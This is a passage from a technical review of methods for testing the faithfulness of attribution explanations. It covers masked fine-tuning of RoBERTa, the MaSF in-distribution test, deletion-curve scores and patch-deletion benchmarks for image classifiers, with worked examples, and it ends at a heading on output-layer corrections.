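Madsen and colleagues tested masked fine-tuning on 16 datasets, which cover sentiment, paraphrase, grammar, inference between sentences, medical diagnosis and question answering. They used two sizes of RoBERTa, with 125 million and 355 million parameters, and five random seeds for each setting. On average, performance on unmasked texts did not fall, and on some tasks it rose slightly. For comparison, they also trained models only on masked texts, which lowered performance and often failed to converge.

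The average excludes runs that did not converge. On two datasets from bAbI, a collection of artificial stories with questions about them, up to three of the larger model's five runs failed to converge even with masked fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues report these runs for the individual datasets and attribute the failures to RoBERTa's default training settings, which were not designed for artificial data. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by tuning the settings.

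They then tested texts with every token masked. Only the length of such a text is left, so a model can do little better than always predict the most frequent class. If 70% of a set of reviews are negative, for example, a model that calls every fully masked review negative is right 70% of the time, while one that calls them all positive is right only 30% of the time. RoBERTa did worse than always predicting the most frequent class without masked fine-tuning, but reached that level with it.

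This check is useful because it's one of the few cases where the correct response to a masked input is known. However, it covers only one extreme, so a model could pass it and still behave strangely on half-masked texts. It is also lenient for tasks with two texts, because Madsen and colleagues mask only one of them. In SNLI they mask the premise, but the label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone, so a good model should do much better than always predicting the most frequent class.

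### How the MaSF test works

At masking rates between the extremes, nobody knows what accuracy to expect. Madsen and colleagues therefore examine the network's internal activations, using a test that other researchers had developed for images. The test is called MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), after the three operations it applies in turn. It records the activations on randomly masked texts, then checks whether texts masked according to an attribution produce similar ones.

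1. **Collect reference values.** Run the model on validation texts masked in the same way as the training texts. For each internal dimension of each layer, record the largest activation at any position in the text. A network the size of RoBERTa-base, with 12 layers of 768 dimensions, gives 9,216 reference distributions.
2. **Compute a p-value for each dimension.** Run the model on a test text and find the share of reference values below the new one. If the share is 0.99, only 1% of the reference values are as high, and the p-value is 0.01. Unusually low values count in the same way.
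3. **Combine the dimensions of a layer by Simes's method.** Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest, multiply the i-th by N/i, and take the smallest result. For 0.01, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.45 the products are 0.04, 0.08, 0.40 and 0.45, so the result is 0.04. Compare this with the results for the validation texts to get a p-value for the layer.
4. **Combine the layers by Fisher's method.** Add up the logarithms of their p-values and multiply by −2. Two layers with p-values of 0.06 and 0.20 give −2 · (ln 0.06 + ln 0.20) = 8.8. If 3% of validation texts have a higher total, the p-value for this text is 0.03.
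5. **Combine the texts.** Apply Simes's method again to the p-values of all the test texts. If the result is below 0.05, reject the hypothesis that the masked test set is in-distribution.

The tests must be combined because 9,216 separate tests at the 5% level would produce about 460 false alarms for an ordinary text. Likewise, a single text with a p-value of 0.03 is unremarkable in a test set of 1,000, where about 30 should score that low by chance.

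Madsen and colleagues repeated the test for every attribution method and at every level of masking. This matters because masks chosen from an attribution may look nothing like the random masks used in training. Neither Hooker and colleagues nor Hase and colleagues ran such a test on their own masked inputs.

After masked fine-tuning, the masked test sets passed the in-distribution test in almost all cases, whereas without it they did not pass consistently. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, masked texts appeared fairly in-distribution even for a RoBERTa fine-tuned without masks. Madsen and colleagues suspect that 7,542 training examples were too few to make the model forget the mask token. On bAbI-2, fully masked texts failed the test after masked fine-tuning, although the model's accuracy on them was fine. This is probably because random masking rarely hides every token. The chance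 is 1 in 101 for a text of 100 tokens, so the reference values include few fully masked texts.

### What a pass can show

The null hypothesis in MaSF is that an input is in-distribution. The test can find evidence against this hypothesis, but failing to find any doesn't prove that the input is in-distribution. Madsen and colleagues state this limitation and recommend checking with several different tests.

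MaSF could miss a problem in several ways. It compares each dimension with its own reference values, so an odd combination of individually normal activations may pass. It takes the largest activation in a text and ignores where it occurred. The reference values come from texts masked at every rate, so they are a broad standard for a text with, say, 30% of its tokens masked. MaSF also doesn't examine the model's answers, and normal activations don't guarantee a sensible answer. Ideally, the model would respond to a masked text with the probability of each class given the visible words.

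Even so, the in-distribution test is a clear improvement on judging by accuracy alone, since failing it would have been a good reason to distrust the scores.

### Reading the area between the curves

To score an attribution method, Madsen and colleagues mask the 10% of tokens that it ranks highest, recompute the attribution on the masked text, mask another 10%, and continue until every token is masked. They recompute because when two words are redundant, the second may become important only after the first is masked. They plot the model's performance against the share of tokens masked and compare the curve with one for random masking.

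The score is the area between the two curves. Write b_i for performance after random masking at step i, p_i for performance after masking by the attribution, and Δx for the step size. Then:

ACU = Σ ½ · Δx · [ (b_i − p_i) + (b_{i+1} − p_{i+1}) ]

A second score, RACU, divides this by the area that a perfect attribution would get if its first step brought performance straight down to the level of a fully masked text. Here is an example with invented accuracies and steps of 25%:

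| Tokens masked | Random order | Attribution A | Attribution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| 25% | 86 | 70 | 20 |
| 50% | 76 | 58 | 10 |
| 75% | 64 | 52 | 20 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Attribution A lies 16, 18 and 12 points below the random curve at the three middle steps, so its ACU is 0.25 × 46 = 11.5. The random curve lies 44, 36, 26, 14 and 0 points above the final level of 50, which gives an area of 0.25 × (22 + 36 + 26 + 14) = 24.5, with the first gap counted at half. A's RACU is 11.5/24.5, or 47%.

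Attribution B has an ACU of 44 and a RACU of 180%. The RACU exceeds 100% because masking words in B's order pushes accuracy well below the model's accuracy on an empty text. A *signed* attribution can do this because it separates words that support a label from words that count against it. In a review that calls the acting superb and the script dreadful, a signed attribution for "positive" ranks "superb" first and "dreadful" last. Masking "superb" first leaves "dreadful" in place, and the model switches to the wrong label. An *absolute* attribution ranks words by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, so it removes both words early and leaves little evidence for either label.

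### The scores on SST2

Madsen and colleagues compared nine attribution methods. These are their scores for eight of them on SST2, the film-review sentences, with the smaller RoBERTa. The ninth is a variant of the plain gradient with almost the same score. The last column holds the scores from Recursive ROAR, which retrains the model after each round of masking:

| Attribution method | ACU | RACU | RACU under Recursive ROAR |
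|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search (signed) | 56.4 | 187.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out (signed) | 51.6 | 171.3 | – |
| Integrated gradients (signed) | 31.8 | 105.6 | – |
| Leave-one-out (absolute) | 16.6 | 54.9 | – |
| Integrated gradients (absolute) | 13.7 | 45.3 | 32.9 |
| Plain gradient | 12.2 | 40.4 | 26.1 |
| Gradient × input (absolute) | 7.1 | 23.5 | 18.6 |
| Gradient × input (signed) | −3.7 | −12.2 | – |

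Leave-one-out masks one token at a time and records how much the output changes. Beam search looks for the masking order that most degrades the output, keeping the ten best partial orders at each step.

Most of leave-one-out's apparent advantage over integrated gradients comes from the sign of the attributions. Leave-one-out's faithfulness score of 171.3 is nearly four times integrated gradients' 45.3, but the first figure is for a signed attribution and the second for an absolute one. The absolute version of leave-one-out scores only 54.9. The signed versions also have extra information, because the procedure explains the true label and then scores the model against that label.

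The scores for absolute integrated gradients, which rose from 32.9 to 45.3, aren't directly comparable either. Both experiments used RoBERTa-base, but one used a single network with masked fine-tuning, while the other retrained a network at each level of masking. Each RACU is divided by an area from its own experiment. Recursive ROAR also leaks the label through the choice of masks, which can keep the retrained networks accurate and lower the attribution's score. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge these problems, yet they describe their approach as drastically outperforming Recursive ROAR on faithfulness, even though higher attribution scores don't make a test better.

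The order of the methods is more useful than the size of their scores. On SST2, the three methods that have both scores rank in the same order under Recursive ROAR and masked fine-tuning. On bAbI-2, the plain gradient scored clearly higher than absolute integrated gradients under Recursive ROAR (57.8 to 42.0), but after masked fine-tuning it scored 96.3 to 98.3, with overlapping confidence intervals. On IMDB film reviews, integrated gradients scored higher than the plain gradient under Recursive ROAR (35.1 to 25.4) and lower after masked fine-tuning (35.4 to 47.8), though the last two intervals also overlap. The choice between retraining and masked fine-tuning therefore affects which gradient method looks best, at least on some datasets.

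### The missing comparison

Madsen and colleagues also claim that masked fine-tuning makes the attributions themselves more faithful, especially those that work by masking. They did not test this directly by scoring the same attribution methods on RoBERTa with and without masked fine-tuning, because they consider a deletion test on the ordinary model invalid. They base the claim instead on the argument that leave-one-out should work better when the model has been trained on masked inputs, and on an imperfect comparison with Recursive ROAR.

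The argument is reasonable, but some version of the experiment was possible. On BoolQ, masked texts were fairly close to in-distribution for the ordinary model too, so the paper's own standard would have allowed at least a rough comparison. A test that replaces words with plausible alternatives would also have worked on both models.

### Judging masking methods by masking

Leave-one-out and beam search scored best on most of the datasets. Madsen and colleagues expected this because both methods use the masks that the model now handles well. Another possible explanation is that both methods closely resemble the test itself. An SST2 sentence often has about ten tokens, so the test's first step masks roughly one of them. Leave-one-out has already tried masking each token and picked the one whose masking hurts the prediction most, and it does the same at every later step. Beam search explicitly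 optimises the test score. Both methods would therefore do well on this test even if masking were a poor way to find out what the model used.

If faithfulness means predicting the effect of masking, a method that measures this effect directly is correct by definition. This defense of the result is consistent, but it means the high score is no longer independent evidence for the method.

The advantage also depends on the length of the text. On Anemia, a set of long, repetitive medical records, absolute leave-one-out scored 49.2 and the plain gradient 62.1. When several passages carry the same information, masking one token changes little, so leave-one-out is less able to identify the tokens that matter. But the test masks 10% of the record at once, which can remove many of the repetitions.

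Computing time also limits the masking methods. Scoring the smaller RoBERTa on all 16 datasets took 38 minutes per seed, not counting the time to compute attributions. Computing leave-one-out on IMDB alone took 25 hours, and beam search was too slow for IMDB and three other datasets with long texts.

An independent check would need a case where the right answer is known in advance. Madsen and colleagues mention earlier work that creates one by planting an artificial cue in the training data and testing whether the attribution method identifies it. They object that a model trained on altered data isn't the model of interest. The objection is fair, but a few such cases could still show whether leave-one-out deserves to rank first.

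### Why scores don't compare models

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) show why a developer choosing between two classifiers should not assume that the one whose attributions score higher is easier to explain. They took BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for four tasks, ranked the words of each text by integrated gradients, and replaced them one by one with an "unknown" token until the prediction changed. Their score, *fidelity*, is one minus the average share of tokens they had to replace.

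On Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless, the two classifiers performed about equally well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances the classes) of 90.3 for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa. Fidelity was 30.4 for BERT and 11.8 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same on 86% of the comments, however many words were missing, while BERT's stayed the same on only 9%.

About 91% of the comments are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment will hardly ever make it toxic. RoBERTa's tendency to keep predicting "harmless" is therefore arguably the better behaviour, though it gets the lower score. Crothers and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit a model that switches to "toxic". They also found that the average activations of masked texts moved away from the average for the original data as more words were masked, by different amounts in the two models.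 On short film reviews, masking two words was enough to put a text far outside the training data.

Masked fine-tuning should reduce the part of this problem that comes from strange inputs, but it can't remove the rest. An ideal model trained on random masks would give an empty comment a 91% probability of being harmless, so harmless comments would still never switch labels and fidelity would still be low.

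Scores also differ between models in Madsen and colleagues' experiments. On BoolQ, the plain gradient has a RACU of 50.1 with the smaller RoBERTa and 24.8 with the larger one. The gradient may be a worse guide to the larger model, or the larger model may rely on more words, so that masking any few of them does little damage. The score alone is not enough to tell which is true. Crothers and colleagues recommend using such tests to compare attribution methods on one model, which is also the safest use of masked fine-tuning.

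### Autoregressive language models

BERT and RoBERTa process a whole text at once. Most current chatbots use *autoregressive* models, which predict each token from the ones before it and usually have no mask token. Madsen and colleagues left these models to future work but suggested some approaches. A developer could hide random input tokens during further training while still training the model to predict the next token, convert the model into one that processes text in both directions, or tell a chatbot in the prompt that some of the text has been redacted.

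Few researchers seem to have followed this up by late 2026. The closest match is still the word dropout that Vafa and colleagues applied to GPT-2 in 2021. More recent tests of attributions for language models rely on the removal operator. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the highest-ranked tokens with whitespace in its deletion test. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to up to 20% of the context, which keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions.

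How unusual such inputs are depends heavily on the model. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google: one they had fine-tuned on film-review sentences and a general one trained to follow instructions. They called a text out-of-distribution if the model predicted it less well than 99% of the original sentences. When mask tokens replaced the important words, at most 0.5% of texts were out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned version, compared with 93% to 99% for the general one. Blocking attention instead reduced the general version's range to 63% to 81%.

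The low figures for the fine-tuned version, which had no masked training, may not mean that it handles masked text reliably. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to changes of style. A masked text may therefore not register as unusual, even if the model responds to it arbitrarily. Hase and colleagues added masks to training because they were concerned about such arbitrary responses.

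Their own solution does not change the tested model. A second language model, the editor, rewrites the highest-ranked words so that the text fits a different label. The best attribution lets the editor change the prediction by rewriting the fewest words. For the general version of Gemma, only 1% to 11% of the edited texts were out-of-distribution.

In this test on the fine-tuned Gemma, leave-one-out did slightly worse than the size of the gradient with all three editors. With one editor, leave-one-out needed 35.5% of the words, compared with 33.5% for the gradient and 44.6% for a random order. Leave-one-out may have suffered because this model had never trained on missing words, so the result doesn't refute Madsen and colleagues. But it suggests that leave-one-out may not have a large lead when the test doesn't use masks. Using an editor also has a weakness, since it may flip the prediction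 through a shortcut that has little to do with the original words.

A developer can also build masks into a language model from the beginning, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe this as extending masked fine-tuning to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions. It works in blocks, and each block can draw only on itself and earlier blocks. During training, a noise level between 0 and 1 sets the probability that each token is masked, much as r does in masked fine-tuning. An input token's attribution is the change in the output's raw score when that token is masked, which makes it a form of leave-one-out.

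The Guide Labs team separates two requirements for a faithful attribution. *Validity* means the model was trained on the kind of altered input the test uses. *Agreement* means the attribution correctly predicts what the alteration will do. Training on masks can provide only validity, so researchers still have to measure agreement for each attribution method.

Training on masked inputs may not be enough to make deletion tests valid. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that adding extra mask tokens to the input of LLaDA, another diffusion language model trained on masks, makes its answers worse. LLaDA's training had evidently not made masks neutral inputs. Further fine-tuning with a loss designed to counter the effect reduced it but slightly lowered performance. However, a mask in a diffusion model marks a place to be filled, which is not quite the same as a missing word.

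For text generation, unlike classification, one must also specify which output the attribution should explain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words before "noir" help to predict it, but its meaning comes from "black". In an experiment with 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total attribution and the question 25%. A reader who wanted to know which part of the prompt mattered could easily misread such a result.

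Nguyen therefore recommends that a deletion test alter only the features that the attribution covers, hold everything else fixed, and rescore the original answer instead of generating a new one. Masked training for such a model would have to match the test. If the test removes words only from the prompt, training should mask mainly prompts and leave the answers complete. If the test also removes words that the model has generated, training has to mask words in the answers too.

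## Deleting image patches before and after masked fine-tuning

RoBERTa's pretraining already includes a mask token, so masked fine-tuning only has to preserve and extend what the model learned about it. Image classifiers usually have no such token. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so a tester has to fill each deleted patch with some colour. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each one into a token that also records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so a tester can delete a patch by leaving out its token.

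### Training with half of the patches missing

Jain and colleagues compared the two designs on ImageNet. They blackened patches for a ResNet-50 and dropped tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's predictions were mostly unrelated to the photograph. When the transformer's prediction changed, the new class tended to be related to the old one, as with "flatworm" and "sea slug".

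Missingness bias also made the ResNet's explanations unstable. LIME hides patches by filling them with a colour, and Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different colours. The patches LIME scored highest for the ResNet overlapped between colours only slightly more than randomly chosen patches would have.

This comparison changes both the network and the removal operator. When Jain and colleagues blackened patches for the transformer too, it was still much less biased than the ResNet, though dropping tokens worked better, so both differences seem to matter. Transformers can still be biased. The brain-scan model that drifted towards "healthy" in Sridhar and colleagues' experiments was a vision transformer with zeroed patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) says that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias, but Jain and colleagues concluded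 only that it substantially reduces the bias.

They then trained both networks again with a random half of the patches missing, blackened for the ResNet and dropped for the transformer. The new ResNet kept its predictions through many more deletions, while the new transformer behaved much like the old one. The deletion test also began to work for the ResNet. Deleting patches in the order given by its own LIME scores now flipped its predictions sooner than using random scores, the transformer's scores or those of a second ResNet.

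Jain and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks need this retraining but transformers do not, as long as the tester drops tokens. A tester can then explain the original transformer without a surrogate. This conclusion is based on how often predictions flip. Two networks' predictions can flip equally often but on different images, so when the stakes are high, a tester should still compare the original and retrained transformers image by image.

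Few testers seem to have adopted either remedy as standard practice. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) evaluates a new attribution method for vision transformers by setting 196 patches to zero one by one, without dropping tokens. *endoExplain* (2026) reports deletion tests on a classifier of colonoscopy images. On 172 images that the classifier scored highly, deleting the regions marked by five attribution methods lowered the raw score by an average of 0.518 to 1.687, depending on the method, while deleting random regions lowered it by 1.906. The attributions may be poor, or the classifier may be reacting to the deletions themselves; these results don't show which.

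### The in-domain single-deletion score

Jain and colleagues trained with half of the patches missing, but then tested with anything from a few patches to nearly all of them removed. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid this mismatch by deleting only one patch at a time, both in training and in the test. They call the result the *in-domain single-deletion score*, where "in-domain" means the same as in-distribution. The procedure is:

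1. Divide every image into a 4 × 4 grid of 16 patches.
2. Fine-tune the classifier for 30 passes through the training data. In half of the images, set one randomly chosen patch to zero, which after the usual rescaling of pixel values is the average colour of the dataset.
3. Compute an attribution for each intact test image and add up the scores inside each patch.
4. Delete the patches one at a time, and record how far each deletion lowers the raw score (*logit*) of the image's class.
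5. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the 16 attribution sums and the 16 drops, and average it over all test images.

A score of 1 means that the attribution puts the patches in exactly the order of their effects, and a random attribution scores about 0. With P patches and no ties, the correlation for one image is:

r = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( P · (P² − 1) )

Here d is the difference between a patch's two ranks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image has only four patches and a logit of 9.0 when intact:

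| Patch | Logit without it | Drop | Rank by drop | Attribution sum | Rank by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| B | 7.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 3 |
| C | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.20 | 2 |
| D | 9.4 | −0.4 | 4 | −0.30 | 4 |

The attribution swaps the ranks of B and C, so Σd² is 2 and r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Deleting patch D raises the logit, so D counts against the class, and the attribution correctly gives it a negative score. If the tester ignored the signs, D would have a score of 0.30 and move up to second place. The attribution ranks of A, B, C and D would be 1, 4, 3 and 2, Σd² would be 8, and r would fall to 0.2.

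The score depends only on the order of the drops. Doubling every logit would leave it at 0.8, so a network can't score higher merely by being more confident. Hesse and colleagues therefore use the score to compare networks as well as attribution methods, which is risky with tests that add up changes in confidence. However, if a network relies on all 16 patches about equally, the drops hardly differ and their order is close to arbitrary, so even a good attribution may score badly.

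### Why the training and test masks match

During fine-tuning, the network sees an intact image half of the time and an image with one of its 16 patches deleted the other half, so each patch is missing 1/32 of the time. The test compares the intact image with each of its 16 damaged copies. If the intact image is counted once per comparison, the test has the same proportions of intact and damaged images as fine-tuning.

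The exact ratio probably matters less than how well training covers the possible masks. With at most one patch deleted, there are only 17 masks, including the empty one. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the network trains with each patch missing about 40,000 times per pass. EVAL-X's evaluator had to generalise from a tiny fraction of the possible masks. The match still depends on the training and test photographs coming from the same distribution.

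Hesse and colleagues also prove that these masks carry no information about the class. Write C for the class, M for the mask and H for entropy, the number of bits needed on average to specify something. The information that the mask gives about the class is:

I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C)

H(M | C) is the uncertainty about the mask that remains once the class is known. The mask is empty with probability 1/2 and removes any given patch with probability 1/32, so H(M) = ½ · 1 + 16 · (1/32) · 5 = 3 bits. The mask is chosen at random, independently of the class, so knowing that the image shows a zebra doesn't help predict which patch, if any, is missing. H(M | C) is therefore also 3 bits, and I(C; M) = 0.

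When the mask does not depend on the image, the mask-leakage formula of Rong and colleagues leaves only the information in the surviving pixels, which is what a deletion test should measure. Cutting out regions along the outlines of objects would make the mask depend on the image, and the proof would fail, so the test uses a fixed grid.

### Accuracy before and after

Fine-tuning slightly improved ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images, from 76.12% to 76.92%. It raised accuracy more, from 41.94% to 53.97%, when Hesse and colleagues deleted the patch of each image whose removal did the most damage. Both networks received images with one patch missing, so the ordinary ResNet must have been making poor use of the remaining pixels.

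Results for other networks were similar. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, gained 0.48 points on intact images and 9.92 on damaged ones. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, gained 1.31 and 6.63. A ResNet-50 without its normalisation layers lost 0.67 points on intact images, the largest loss in the comparison. Some of the gains may come from the 30 extra passes through the training data rather than from the masks. Fine-tuning a control network on intact images alone would show how much.

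Even after fine-tuning, deleting the worst patch lowers the ResNet's score by 23 points. Hesse and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of important information. That is reasonable, though the figure is pessimistic by design because the tester tries all 16 deletions and keeps the most harmful one.

### How the rankings moved

To see what fine-tuning changed, Hesse and colleagues ran the same test on the original ResNet-50. The two rankings of attribution methods had a correlation of 0.89, so most of the order survived, but the leader changed:

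| Attribution method | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.302 | 0.192 |
| Integrated gradients, from a noise image | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated gradients, from a blank image | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Plain gradient (absolute) | 0.183 | 0.127 |

Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM. RISE averages the model's outputs over many randomly masked copies of the image. The version of integrated gradients that starts from noise moved into first place. The ordinary version overtook Layer-CAM but stayed behind Grad-CAM.

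Integrated gradients took the lead after fine-tuning because its scores hardly changed, while the three CAM methods each lost about 0.11. Perhaps the original network reacted most strongly to grey squares that covered part of the main object, where CAM maps usually point. But each network also had its own attributions, so the change in scores could come from the attributions as well as from the drops. Even the best standard method, with a correlation of 0.255, predicted the order of the drops only weakly.

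Fine-tuning also made the signs of the scores more important. On the original network, integrated gradients from a noise image scored 0.261 with signs and 0.209 with absolute values. On the fine-tuned network, they scored 0.255 and 0.125, so the gap more than doubled. Ordinary deletion tests, which remove patches cumulatively, had favoured absolute values. Hesse and colleagues found that signed scores did better in those tests too when the attribution was recomputed after every deletion. They suggest that signs matter most when the damaged image is still close to the one the attribution explains.

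The ranking was stable under other changes to the test. Five networks fine-tuned with different random seeds gave almost identical rankings, with correlations of at least 0.996. Using 4 or 64 patches instead of 16 gave correlations of 0.93 and 0.90 with the original ranking. Fine-tuning and testing with random noise or blur instead of the average colour gave correlations of 0.99 and 0.96. This agreement is striking because rankings in ordinary deletion tests can depend heavily on the removal operator. The operators may agree once each network has been trained on the operator used to test it. Comparing the operators on the network before fine-tuning would test this.

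*DECAF* (You, 2026) repeated the test and got nearly the same scores for integrated gradients as before, 0.252 starting from a noise image and 0.194 starting from a blank one. It also tested more attribution methods and averaged the results over ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16. KernelSHAP scored 0.447, ahead of DeepLIFT (0.341), which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. KernelSHAP has an unfair advantage because it queries the model on images with the same kind of patch deletion that the test uses.

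KernelSHAP lost its lead over RISE on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images, where You changed parts of the bird by painting over them or replacing their texture. KernelSHAP scored 0.299 and RISE 0.302, although RISE had scored only 0.179 on ImageNet. The two tests used different images and networks as well as different alterations, so the alterations may not explain the whole change. Still, a high single-deletion score is weak evidence that a method would predict the effect of other alterations.

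### Comparing the fine-tuned network with the original

The network in this test is not the one that the developer first trained. Hesse and colleagues checked in three ways how much fine-tuning had changed it, using the difference between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an ordinary VGG-16 as a yardstick:

| Average absolute difference | ResNet-50, before and after | VGG-16, before and after | ResNet-50 and VGG-16 |
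|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the image's class | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM map | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.193 |

For the third check, Hesse and colleagues picked random channels in the last convolutional layer and found that the images that activated each channel most strongly were largely the same before and after fine-tuning. They take the results as a strong indication that the fine-tuned networks still use very similar features.

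### What single deletions miss

Deleting one patch at a time keeps testing close to training, but it cannot show how patches work together. Suppose the X-ray classifier from the earlier example could use the hospital tag in either corner. Deleting one tag would then leave its output unchanged, so an attribution that correctly marks both would get a poor score.

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test treats patches as if they acted independently. They argue that every explanation simplifies the network and that no single degree of simplification is correct. This is fair, but the assumption affects which networks look easy to explain. BagNet-33, which processes small regions separately and adds up the evidence from them, scored 0.797, more than three times the best result for ResNet-50. Regions in BagNet hardly interact, so a test that deletes one patch at a time suits it unusually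 well.

The same caution applies to the finding that scores fall as ResNets deepen from 18 to 152 layers. The attributions may be worse for deeper networks, or those networks may combine distant patches in ways that can't be measured by deleting one patch at a time.

The test could be modestly extended by deleting pairs of patches as well. Sixteen patches form 120 pairs, so the network would have to learn 137 masks instead of 17, which still looks manageable. Covering every combination would take 65,536 masks. The patches are also large, about 56 × 56 pixels in a standard image, and the score does not depend on where the attribution falls within each one. Smaller patches did not help much, since with 64 of them most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. Each network also needs its own fine-tuning, which took about seven hours for a ResNet-50.

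### Feature perturbation augmentation

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, kept the cumulative deletion test and trained networks on varied masks to prepare them for it. On ImageNet and on Food101, a set of food photographs, they masked half of the training batches. For each masked batch, they drew a rate between 0% and 30%, set pixels to zero at that rate, and expanded a few of the zeroed pixels into squares of up to 10 × 10 pixels.

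The training masks are random, as in F-Fidelity, so the same network can be used to test every attribution method. But they only approximate the test masks. A test that deletes most of an image damages it far more than training did, and Brocki and Chung describe their method as a heuristic.

Training on masked images also reduces accuracy. ResNet-50 fell from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101. A smaller ResNet fell from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10. These networks trained on masked images from the start, and masking may have removed the labeled object from some of them.

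To score an attribution, Brocki and Chung delete pixels in order from most to least important and plot the logit, then do the same in the opposite order. The score is the area between the two curves, and higher is better. These are some of the results on Food101, where random attributions score 0:

| Attribution method | Ordinary network | Trained on masks |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad × input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
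| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient × input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Plain gradient, absolute | 15.5 | 24.8 |

After masked training, the signed methods ranked highest, while the best and worst of the absolute methods stayed the same. The deletion curves may explain the signed methods' rise. A signed attribution ranks evidence against the class as least important, so deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first should initially raise the logit. This happened in the network trained on masked images, but in the ordinary network the logit fell immediately, presumably because damaging the image lowered it more than removing counter-evidence raised it.

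The jump may be large partly because a signed method can push one of the curves above its starting point, which adds area that an absolute method has little chance to gain. Training on zeroed pixels may also have made the network's gradients better at predicting the effect of zeroing, in which case the attributions improved along with the test. Scoring the ordinary network's attributions on the masked network would help separate these effects.

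All the basic gradient methods beat random attributions here, but they did worse than random in ROAR. Brocki and Chung suspect that ROAR's retraining causes the difference.

Their results also conflict with those of Hesse and colleagues. SmoothGrad × input is among the best methods in this test, but Hesse and colleagues' combination of SmoothGrad with gradient × input scored −0.005, no better than chance. Both tests prepare the network for their masks, but they can still disagree about a method because they delete very different units. Positive and negative pixel scores can cancel when added up over a large patch, while a test of single pixels uses each score separately.

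### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, leave the network's weights alone and change how it processes a gap. Their method, *layer masking*, gives convolutional networks something close to a transformer's ability to drop patches. It passes the mask through the network together with the image, and at each convolutional or pooling layer it does the following:

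1. Set the hidden positions to zero, then fill a narrow strip just inside the gap with averages of the neighbouring visible values.
2. Apply the layer as usual.
3. Mark a position in the output as visible if the layer's filter covered at least one visible input there.

Near its end, the network normally averages each feature over the whole image, but layer masking averages only over the visible positions. Many filters detect edges, and without the filled strip, the abrupt border of a gap would activate them strongly.

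Balasubramanian and Feizi removed 16 × 16-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs and measured the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve, where higher means that the network kept more of its accuracy:

| Removal operator | Random patches first | Most relevant patches first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 |

When deleted patches were filled with black or grey, deleting random patches did more damage than deleting the most relevant ones, so a deletion test would have rated a random order as the better explanation. This is probably because randomly deleted patches form scattered squares that look like a maze or a crossword, while the relevant patches form one compact region. Layer masking restored the expected order without any training.

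Layer masking also reduced the influence of the mask's shape. Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects with masks that matched their outlines, then cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which keeps the area but destroys the shape. A network that recognises sunglasses from a sunglasses-shaped hole should do relatively well with the intact mask. Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the intact masks and the highest with the rearranged ones, so the network relied least on shape when layer masking was used.

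The advantage depends on how the network was trained. Many modern training recipes include grey regions as data augmentation. For a ResNet-50 trained this way, replacing random patches with grey gave an area of 0.723, against 0.605 for layer masking. Such a network has in effect had some masked training already, so a tester should check the recipe before building a surrogate or choosing an operator.

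Even this network responded to the outlines of some objects, such as sunglasses and standing stones. Training on images with grey regions can teach a network to tolerate gaps in general, but a dark hole shaped like sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. Deleting whole objects therefore requires an operator that also hides the outline, or the coarse grid that Hesse and colleagues use.

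## Correcting only the output layer: MCal and KAFT-C

Masked training usually changes a network's hidden layers, which requires computing time and access to the weights. Two methods from 2026 leave those layers unchanged. MCal, which Sridhar and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adds a small correction to the outputs of a finished model to undo its missingness bias. KAFT-C, from Cai and colleagues, retrains only the last layer, on the features that an attribution ranks highest. If these corrections are good enough, a tester can do without most of the computing time and access that masked training requires.

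### How MCal works
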